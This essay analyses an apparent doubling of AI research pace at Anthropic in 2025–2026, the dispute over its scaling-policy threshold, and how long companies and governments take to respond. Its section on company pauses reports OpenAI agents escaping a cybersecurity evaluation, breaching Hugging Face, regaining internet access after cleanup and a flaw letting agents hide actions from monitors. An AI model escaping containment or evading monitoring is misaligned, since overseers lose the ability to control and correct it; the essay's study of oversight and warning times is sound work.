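The October 2025 onset was identified only in hindsight. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that included a section on automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that its evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could do all the research. Six months later, METR concluded that something like this acceleration was under way.

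Anthropic had also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied standard economic models to that number and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming a line of code was worth as much as before.

Others at METR disagreed, and the assumption about code is a big one, since AI systems can produce a lot of code that nobody needs. More output per researcher also doesn't speed up progress by the same factor if experiments must wait for chips. Still, the estimate got the direction right four months before METR's study.

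Anthropic's next risk report came in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

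In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The October estimate was 1.7, and METR's November estimate was 1.9. These figures are not evidence that doublings are still getting shorter, because the 1.5 was a lower bound, and the 1.7 and 1.9 differ because they were calculated from different sets of models.

Anthropic had a private estimate close to two about ten months after onset, and METR published its own after 13 months. METR took only a week to publish once its work ended, so most of the gap of about three months fell between Anthropic's private estimate and the completion of the outside assessment. The 13 months was still shorter than the 19 that passed before Ho, Denain and colleagues dated the 2024 acceleration, but METR could publish that soon only because it had internal data.

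### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

The difference between "roughly two" and "less than two" matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the levels of capability that call for stronger precautions, and one of them concerns AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main study, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

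Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. She read the study and Anthropic's policy as suggesting that the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, replied in a post on the day of publication (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought they were justified because the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster.

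McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its policy. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it another reason to be careful about what it disclosed.

The two sides may partly be measuring different things. Anthropic's August statement was about how much AI was speeding up research, whereas METR's figure of 2 is the total acceleration from all causes. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its contribution is about 1.8, and Anthropic could truthfully say "not yet" even though its overall pace had doubled. But the estimates are far too imprecise to distinguish 1.8 from 2, let alone 1.97 from 2. Cotra's reading seems more sensible for a threshold meant to give early warning.

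A company that insisted on being sure the pace had doubled would wait much longer. METR's low estimate of 1.3 is about two-thirds of its central estimate. If later estimates are equally uncertain, the low one won't reach 2 until the central one is about 3. On a singular curve, more than a third of the time that remained when the pace doubled would have passed by then.

### How much time the figures leave

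If the acceleration began in October 2025 and follows a singular curve, the time left to the formal limit is t ÷ (s − 1), where t is 12 months. The next table applies this formula to METR's central judgment and to the two values that METR wouldn't find surprising. These calculations are new, and METR has published no such dates.

| Pace in October 2026, relative to onset | Months until the pace is ten times that at onset | Months to the formal limit | Date of the formal limit | Average pace since onset |
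|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 35 | 40 | February 2030 | 1.14× |
| 2× | 10 | 12 | October 2027 | 1.39× |
| 3× | 4 | 6 | April 2027 | 1.65× |

METR's range therefore covers anything from half a year to more than three years, even if the curve is correct. If the acceleration was instead a one-off step to twice the old pace, there is no formal limit and the pace never reaches tenfold.

The last column is hard to reconcile with the AECI. On a singular curve, a pace that climbs from 1 to 2 over a year averages only 1.39, which is below the bottom of the interval for METR's whole-year slope of 1.9. To average 1.9, the pace in October 2026 would have to be about 4.3 times the old one, and the limit would be less than four months away. Even an average of 1.5 requires a current pace of 2.4, which puts the limit less than nine months away.

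A one-off step doesn't have this problem. If the pace rose to 1.9 in October 2025 and stayed there, the average and the current pace are both 1.9, which agrees with the AECI and with METR's overall judgment. The 12-month figure fits the measurements much better if the right average is the 1.4 that METR got from all developers' models. So it is inconsistent to take 1.9 as the current pace and put it straight into the formula for singular growth.

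The date of onset is also uncertain. METR thinks other causes mattered a lot in late 2025, so the feedback from AI may have become strong only later. Suppose other causes raised the pace to 1.2 in October 2025, and AI then raised it from 1.2 to 2 between April and October 2026. The speed-up from AI is then 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67, over six months, and the formal limit is nine months away instead of twelve. A later start leaves less time because the feedback took fewer months to bring the pace to 2.

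The choice of curve matters less for nearby capability levels. The AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. If five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as they roughly did on Epoch's index when it launched, a 32-fold increase in the time horizon takes about 10 months at the new pace, down from about 20 at the old one. A planner who cares about that level therefore has about half the time they expected, even if progress speeds up no further.

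### Why a step and a curve both fit

The mismatch with the average favours a step, but not by enough to settle the question. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 both appeared about six months after onset. If the pace stepped up to 1.9 in October 2025, a model released six months later should be about 6 points above the old line. If the pace was instead climbing smoothly and would double after 12 months, the model should be only about 1 point above it. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, which fits a step, but Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 above, which fits a smooth climb.

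This comparison is rough because Anthropic's line already included Opus 4.6, which came out after the acceleration began. The usual practice is to track the best available model, which was Mythos Preview. But if Mythos Preview was ahead because it belonged to a new family, its score is weak evidence of the pace of research, and Opus 4.7's score is better evidence.

More models of the same kind would not help much to distinguish the two hypotheses over so short a period. A singular curve whose pace doubles in a year stays within about 1.8 AECI points of a straight line with the same start and end. dprkay measured gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between unreleased models and public ones with the same dates. So two versions of what may be the same model can differ by about as much as the two hypotheses' predictions do.

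METR says it might be underestimating the acceleration, and one reason it gives is evidence that some growth rates have recently increased further. Such increases would be expected if growth followed a curve, but also if there was a second step, for example because researchers started using a much better internal model in the summer.

The closest precedent is the acceleration of 2024, which looks like a one-off step. dprkay's fit to Anthropic's models has the same shape as the one Epoch AI found for reasoning models. But the 2024 step came from a new training method, and the success of one method doesn't make new ones arrive more often. If AI's help caused most of the present acceleration, as METR believes, we have more reason to expect another acceleration.

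Epoch's index also gives some reason to doubt how widespread the change is. The best public score has followed a straight line since 2024, with no separate acceleration in October 2025. Anthropic's unreleased models don't count towards that score, so the two results can both be correct. But a monitor who relied on Epoch's index would have seen nothing unusual for most of the time that Anthropic's progress was doubling.

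### How forecasters changed their estimates

Many forecasters took METR's report as a reason to expect automated AI research sooner. thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people, less than a year away. He had already expected something like METR's result and changed his estimates only slightly. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, by contrast, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

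The writer Benjamin Todd reached a similar date by another method, extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, is consistent with both. These forecasts are not entirely independent, since they all rely heavily on the same few companies' accounts of their own work.

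In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards an earlier date for full automation, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He updated only moderately towards runaway progress after full automation, and explained why by dividing the feedback loop into three stages.

In the first stage, more capable AI adds research labour. A moderate rise in capability recently added a lot of labour, so Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to. In the second stage, the extra labour has to increase total research effort even though computing power doesn't grow with it. Davidson changed his mind only a little about this stage. In the third stage, more effort produces more capable AI. Some recent progress came from research getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, which is mild evidence that this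 stage is stronger too. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of its strength by more, because something else must explain the faster progress.

The second stage matters most. Davidson argues that the doubled pace rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, which he had seen economists endorse, but not bottlenecks that take effect a little later. In Forethought's formula, with equal weights on the two inputs, labour alone can speed up progress by a factor of at most 2 when ρ is −1 and about 3 when ρ is −0.6. An AI-driven speed-up close to 2 is therefore hard to reconcile with values of ρ much below −1. It is compatible with −0.6, and in that case the acceleration could end before the pace reached four times the old one.

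METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind several times as Anthropic gave it more detail, and isn't confident in its current view. Since Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, outsiders can't check the part of the study most relevant to whether doublings will keep shortening.

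Ramez Naam doubts that benchmark gains of this kind carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses OpenAI's data to argue that the gap between the two is growing. This is a serious objection to treating the AECI as a measure of research ability, and METR shares part of the worry. It is a weaker objection to the doubling at Anthropic, because Naam uses little data from that company. He says this is because Anthropic hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

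## Measuring how long a response takes

If progress at Anthropic follows a singular curve, it would reach a tenfold pace in four months to three years, based on METR's range. Whether that is enough time depends on how quickly companies and governments can act. Some evidence comes from 2026, when AI companies stopped work several times, the White House reached an agreement with them, and laws from earlier years took effect or were about to.

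The time taken to decide and the response time that follows both have to fit within the warning time.

### Stopping work inside a company

Companies can respond fastest when they can act alone. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs that day. On 20 July it connected the activity to the attack and, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, shut down a service it used for training. OpenAI took a day or two to decide and act.

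OpenAI did much worse in the seven weeks before the alert. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission. The people who handled a first security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this behavior was. They removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected server by 8 July, but the agents regained internet access and set up a new message board the same day. OpenAI's reporting delay was therefore far longer than its response time, even though the teams only had to tell each other within one company.

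Restarting safely also took longer than stopping. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. If the two weeks were over by then, the pause began no later than 4 August, 16 days after the alert. Many training and evaluation jobs for Astra were still waiting for better security on 18 August. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, more than five weeks after the alert. A company that wants to fix its safeguards before its models reach the critical level has to allow for those weeks as well as the time it takes to stop.

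OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

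These were all responses to security failures, which are easier to act on than a trend because a security alert identifies a particular run that someone can switch off. When a capability trend steepens, people still have to decide whether to switch anything off, and what. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development if it can't sufficiently safeguard its systems, but its managers would have to make that judgment themselves, and acting on it would cost the company a lot. The response times measured in 2026 are probably close to the fastest a company could manage after an acceleration.

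A pause also postpones the critical level by at most its own length, so an 11-day pause adds at most 11 days of warning. It adds the full 11 days only if all progress stops, but OpenAI says that its summer pause did not halt all research, and its competitors may carry on during a pause.

### A voluntary agreement in seventeen days

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to pace its progress. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Seventeen days is fast for an agreement between a government and six companies, several of which compete with each other.

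The accord was easier to agree on because it committed the companies to so little. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which the companies voluntarily promise internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. None of these requires a company to slow down. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and names neither a common auditor nor a testing method.

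The first deadlines were set on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, when officials met the companies to discuss implementation. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the second date. If the companies meet these deadlines, the auditors will be in place 110 days after Amodei's essay, and the minimum standards 141 days after it. The signing, which got most of the attention, came about 15% of the way through those 110 days.

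Other parts of the federal government are working at a similar speed. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. An executive order allowed 60 days just to propose a federal definition of super intelligence.

### Laws

New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for developers of the most powerful models, took much longer. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June, and the governor signed it in December, so the decision took about nine months. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a little over twelve months after the signing. Illinois' governor signed a comparable law, SB 315, in July 2026, but the audits it requires don't start until 2028, at least 17 months later.

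The European Union's AI Act is the slowest of the three. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in May 2024. The Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models only from August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. ChatGPT did not exist when the process began, so legislators had to add those rules later.

Much of the delay after a law passes is deliberate, because companies need time to comply and regulators need time to hire staff. Legislators can shorten it. If the RAISE Act had applied from the day the governor signed it, the process would have taken about nine months instead of 22.

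### Talks between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a serious slowdown if it expects the other to keep going. In late September, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

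Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, almost eight weeks after the announcement. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Days earlier, Washington had stepped up efforts to restrict China's access to AI technology. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement may matter a great deal, but it does not slow AI research.

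An agreement to limit AI development would take even longer, because each side would want to verify the other's compliance. Inspections and whistleblower protections could start with existing people and technology. Checks built into chips would probably take years, because they require new chips and companies would keep using the old ones. Even two years of warning looks short for this.

### Which responses fit

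The table compares these cases with the three warning times calculated earlier, which were about 1, 6 and 23 months depending on how fast the doublings shorten. The time to decide starts with the security alert for OpenAI's summer responses, with Amodei's essay for the accord, and with the bill's introduction or proposal for the laws. These starting points make the decision times look shorter, since people had already been asking for such measures.

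| Response | Time to decide | From decision to effect | Total | Warning times it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops the July evaluations | less than a day | about a day | 1–2 days | 1, 6 and 23 months |
| OpenAI's summer training pause | 16 days or less | immediate | 16 days or less | 1, 6 and 23 months |
| OpenAI's September training pause | less than three weeks | immediate | less than three weeks | 1, 6 and 23 months |
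| White House accord, external auditors | 17 days | 93 days (planned) | 3.6 months | 6 and 23 months |
| White House accord, minimum standards | 17 days | 124 days (planned) | 4.6 months | 6 and 23 months |
| RAISE Act | 9 months | 12 months | 22 months | 23 months, barely |
| Illinois SB 315, audits | not counted | at least 17 months | more than 17 months | 23 months, if the decision takes less than about 5 |
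| EU AI Act, enforcement on general-purpose models | 37 months | 26 months | 63 months | none |
| US–China limits on AI development | no agreement yet | years, if chips must be redesigned | unknown | probably none |

With one month of warning, only a company's own decision to stop is fast enough. With six months, there is also time for a voluntary agreement, although the one in the table wouldn't slow anything down. A new law needs about the full 23 months.

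Governments respond more slowly than companies and also get less warning, because they face a reporting delay that a company measuring its own models mostly avoids. The comparison leaves out this delay, so it overstates their warning time. With the three-month delay assumed earlier, the warning times fall to −1.8, 3.3 and 19.9 months. The auditors would then arrive about ten days too late in the middle case, and the RAISE Act would come two months too late in the slow one.

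A pause could in principle make up the difference. If a law takes 22 months and the warning gives only six, every leading company would have to halt progress for about 16 months. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and the companies that paused expected to resume soon.

### Responses prepared before the alarm

All the times in the table are for responses that began from close to nothing. A response that already exists can be used sooner. The European Commission has its enforcement powers now, and New York's law will be in force from January, so if monitoring raises an alarm in the spring of 2027, officials can use them without first waiting 63 or 22 months. The delay will then depend on how long officials take to open a case and reach a decision, which nobody has yet had much chance to measure for a developer whose progress is accelerating.

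A law that takes a long time to pass is therefore nearly useless as a reaction to an alarm, but it can be very useful if legislators pass it beforehand. To do that, they have to guess what powers they will need. A right to see audits doesn't help much if it turns out that research has to stop. This is partly why Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers want governments to prepare ways to pause or slow the automation of AI research, as Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. They warn that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close."

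Preparation can save a lot of time, as OpenAI's new monitoring procedure shows. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding a concern. For the most serious alerts, the staff on call are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. If this works as intended, the response will come within an hour, whereas the response to the signs seen in May took more than seven weeks. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the systems it watches.

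Safeguards prepared in advance also have to be in use. Before July, OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in the evaluations that led to the attack. It calculated afterwards that its current monitors would have caught the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The 30-minute rule works because it requires staff to pause unless they are sure that nothing is wrong. Nobody applies such a rule to trends in capability, where the usual practice is to wait for better data. A rule for trends would be harder to write, because a pause over a false alarm could last for months. But without one, people would start arguing about whether progress has really accelerated on the day the alarm sounds.

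### Whether a crisis would speed things up

The ordinary pace of legislation, such as the EU AI Act's 63 months, may be a poor guide to how fast governments can act in an emergency. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, failed on 15 September 2008. Congress passed a $700 billion rescue for the financial system 18 days later, after rejecting a first version, and the Treasury put the first money into banks on 28 October, 43 days after the failure. By that standard, a government could do a great deal with six months of warning.

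I think this is right about the time it takes to decide, and that the laws in the table don't set a minimum. But even 43 days is longer than the shortest warning time, which is about 36 days before subtracting any reporting delay. For the rescue, the Treasury could also use existing banks and ways of moving money, while an emergency law on AI might need auditors and tests that don't exist yet.

A bigger problem is that the 2008 timetable started with an event everyone could see. An acceleration in AI progress first appears as a change in the slope of a trend, and even Anthropic and METR disagreed about how to interpret it. Four weeks after METR published its report, the White House and the companies were setting dates for promises they had made in September. Governments may well move quickly once they agree there is an emergency, but with AI they might agree only after something has gone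 badly wrong.

Some steps also take as long in a crisis as at any other time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*). When AI progress is ten times as fast as before, 15 days bring as much progress as five months used to.

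They argue more broadly that speeding up technology but not people has the same effect as slowing people down. A century of technological change in a decade would be like living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course. An institution that can respond faster may therefore still make worse decisions.

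The thought experiment assumes that technology in general speeds up tenfold. Speeding up AI research tenfold wouldn't immediately speed up other fields as much, because new medicines and weapons still need experiments and factories. In the early months of an acceleration, governments would mostly face one fast-moving field. The comparison with 1962 is therefore too pessimistic for the period when a warning is supposed to be useful, though it may be about right for later periods.

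### Whether AI can speed up the response

If AI systems can accelerate research, they might also accelerate the response to it, as they already do inside companies. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its new defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. The company fixed the flaws and restarted within 11 days. OpenAI expects models to soon do most security work, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

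But finding a flaw is only one step. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers corrected the error in the source code in February, without knowing that it was a security problem, but didn't release a new version until OpenAI disclosed the flaw. The correction therefore existed for at least seven months without protecting anyone who relied on the released version.

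Outside checks are slow too. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several other weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A response is quicker if outsiders don't check it, but a government might reasonably refuse to rely on one that only the company can vouch for.

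The steps that AI can't speed up limit how much it can shorten a response. Suppose a response takes six months, with three months of drafting and analysis and three of negotiation, hearings and notice periods. If AI makes the drafting and analysis ten times as fast, the response still takes 3.3 months, and no further speedup of that work could bring it below three.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that very capable AI advisers might help a lot, but they argue that people's thinking speed and institutions' schedules would still delay good decisions, and that some of the hardest problems would arrive before AI systems that anyone could trust to solve them. The second point seems more important here. People can avoid some of these delays by letting AI systems make more of the decisions, and in a fast acceleration they would be under great pressure to do so. But in July, OpenAI's agents got around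 the controls meant to contain them, and a government responding to this kind of risk can't simply hand the response to similar systems.

A company's security team can use the newest AI systems months before a regulator can, so AI assistance could shorten the responses that are already fast and leave the slow ones much as they are. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest removing the bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI in government now. This would help, but governments are also slow to buy and approve software.

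## Getting the warning earlier

Governments that can't respond much faster need an earlier warning. In the middle case from earlier (q = 0.76), an alarm at one doubling above the old trend, followed by a three-month reporting delay, leaves a government 3.3 months before the pace reaches tenfold, which is 2.7 months too few if it needs six months to respond.

Those 2.7 months could come from evaluators recognising the acceleration sooner or reporting it faster, or from governments acting on an earlier signal, preparing a response in advance or limiting how fast capability grows.

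### Watching the research itself

Benchmark scores reflect faster research only after a delay. Researchers start using better AI, get more done, and put their ideas into a new model, and only then can anyone test it. If faster research takes three months to show up in a trained model, about the length of a frontier training run, a good measure of the research itself could provide warning up to three months earlier. That would shorten the detection delay just enough to cover the shortfall in the middle case.

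Benchmarks also leave out much of what matters. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that most benchmarks test software engineering, and few test whether AI can come up with research ideas or choose between them. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that public benchmarks can't be used to tell how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

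Anthropic published a measure of this kind, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't used, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic counts Claude as leading the work. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5.

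Anthropic calculated the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. A newer model might rate the same work differently, so the index could rise or fall without any change in the research. Anthropic could check for this by having one model re-rate both the February and August records, and outsiders could rate a sample by hand. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that other AI companies could reproduce the index with third-party validation.

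Even a perfectly accurate share is hard to extrapolate, because two measurements fit different trends equally well. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, Claude will lead 51% of the work in February 2027. If instead the odds that Claude leads a piece of work keep multiplying by about 35 every six months (taking the February 2026 share as 1%), it will lead 92%.

More seriously, the index would have missed the start of the present acceleration. METR dates the onset to October 2025, but four months later Claude was still leading less than 1% of the work. Other causes may have started the acceleration, as METR suspects, or AI may already have been helping a lot as an assistant. The share at AL3 or above might have given an earlier warning, but it is now over 90% and has almost no room left to rise. Each level on the scale is informative only for a while, so monitors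 need to follow several.

### When a rising share doesn't mean faster progress

AI can take over a growing share of research without speeding it up much. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the steps that aren't sped up limit the speed of the whole process.

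Suppose that AI does its share of the work instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed and one step at a time. With a 26% share, research is at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. With an 80% share it is at most 5 times as fast, and with 90%, 10 times. A share that rises steadily can have little effect for a long time and a very large one as it nears 100%. The formula is too simple for Anthropic. METR's estimates imply that AI has made progress there about 1.8 times as fast, presumably because Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead.

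A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected to measures of this kind because AI also changes what work a company does. For example, a team might complete 100 pieces of work a month, then get an AI system that completes another 35, all minor jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. If each piece counts equally, AI now leads 35 out of 135, or 26%, although it has taken over none of the original work. Redwood Research similarly argued that even if AI writes 90% of code, engineers are probably less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

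Researcher productivity is closer to what matters, but researchers disagree on how to convert it into a pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if its staff's productivity gain were about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean a gain of about 40 times and considers that far too high. The post estimates that progress would double if researchers worked about 5 times as fast, and that the AI Futures Project's model would put the figure at around 8. In METR's informal poll, a twelvefold gain corresponded to a roughly doubled pace, which puts it between the 8 and 40 estimates.

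These estimates differ by a factor of eight, so a productivity survey alone can't yet serve as an alarm. Readers can also easily find such a survey reassuring. In May 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. By METR's dating, the acceleration had begun seven months earlier.

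Chan, Padarath and colleagues think that monitors should combine several measures, since none tracks automation perfectly. They suggest recording how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it uses its computing power and what share of its research spending goes to capital rather than staff. Surveys are easy to run, but randomised trials comparing human and AI work take much more effort. A shift in several of these measures at once would be much stronger evidence than a rise in Anthropic's index alone. But using more measures increases the risk of a false alarm. If each of 14 independent indicators has a 2.3% chance of giving a false alarm, there is a 28% chance that at least one will, so a monitor should decide in advance how many must go off before it issues a warning.

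### Measuring the feedback loop

Ord proposes that governments require frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stage of training and the reinforcement learning that follows. Growth can become singular only if generation times shrink, and a company knows how long a model took to build before anyone outside has tested it. A fall from six months to three would be a useful warning even if the new model's scores were still on the old trend.

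Generation times would be most useful for telling apart curves that look the same in capability data. If the rate of progress has doubled but generations take as long as before, each generation must be bringing a larger improvement, and growth can't become singular until generations start getting shorter. Growth could still be dangerously fast, so an unchanged generation time doesn't rule out danger. The measure also becomes ambiguous if a company improves one model continuously, because someone has to decide which changes count as a new generation.

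Estimating r, the returns to research effort, could in principle give a warning before onset, because r determines whether automated research would keep accelerating. According to Chan and colleagues, better estimates require data on how companies divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. Anthropic has published a different breakdown. Mint reports that in one week of July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. That figure helps in judging whether safety research is keeping up, but it is almost no help in estimating r.

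Anthropic has also disclosed that about 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering at any one time in August. Regular counts would show how fast the automated workforce is growing, though not how good the agents are. If companies published these counts with the spending data, forecasters could at least rule out some values of q. The pace takes more than twice as long to reach tenfold when q is 0.9 as when it is 0.76, so even a rough estimate of q would help governments decide what to prepare.

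However, Ord's work on singular growth shows that past data can't settle the question. He recommends also looking at how the returns have been changing and how far generation time can fall. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concludes that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It still recommends collecting better indicators, because outsiders now depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

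### Cutting the reporting delay

Better indicators don't help a government that gets the results three months late, which was about the delay between Anthropic's private estimate and METR's published one. If evaluators were already inside the company when the evidence appeared, the delay might fall to two weeks. In the middle case, that would raise the warning time from 3.3 to 5.8 months, less than a week short of the six months the government needs.

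Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could see results on unreleased models. In METR's study, such results made the acceleration much clearer. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish said the study was a separate project but a good illustration of why embedding evaluators is a good idea.

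Embedded evaluators need permission to report what they find, as well as access. If Anthropic can redact what they write, as it did with METR's study, officials may still get the conclusion without the evidence. One solution is to let evaluators send the full version to a government in confidence. This would meet McCandlish's objection that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster, although the government would have to keep those details secret.

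Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, possibly with figures combined across the industry. Combined figures would protect trade secrets but could hide an acceleration at one company. If five companies are progressing at the same pace and only one doubles its pace, the average rises by only 20%. A regulator trying to detect an intelligence explosion therefore needs each company's figures separately.

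Voluntary arrangements also depend on a company's continued goodwill, which is why Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardised reports. They find that existing reporting frameworks either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. The laws they cite include New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency in frontier AI. A state with such a law could therefore still learn about an acceleration from the news.

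One proposal is for companies to report what fraction of research contributions AI produces, how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient, incidents involving internal systems, and their procedures for using AI in high-stakes research decisions. Governments could also require independent evaluations before a company starts using a new system internally, or place auditors in its offices, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does with resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

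The timing of the reports matters as much as their contents. If a company reports every quarter and takes a month to prepare the figures, officials learn of an event between one and four months after it happens. The average delay is two and a half months, only slightly shorter than the three months assumed here. Monthly reports that take a week to prepare would reduce the average to about three weeks, which would add almost two months of warning in the middle case.

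### Acting when too little time is left

Safety frameworks usually tie a response to a level of capability or a pace of progress. This works only if the threshold is far enough below the dangerous level for the response to take effect in time, and how far depends on how fast progress is accelerating. A better rule is to act when the forecast time until the dangerous level falls to the time the response needs to take effect.

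With a constant q, the time left to the formal limit is T ÷ s. The critical level is itself a pace, so subtracting the time that will still be left at that pace gives the time to the critical level. Setting this equal to the time needed to act gives the latest safe trigger:

1 ÷ (pace at the trigger) = 1 ÷ (critical pace) + (time needed ÷ T)

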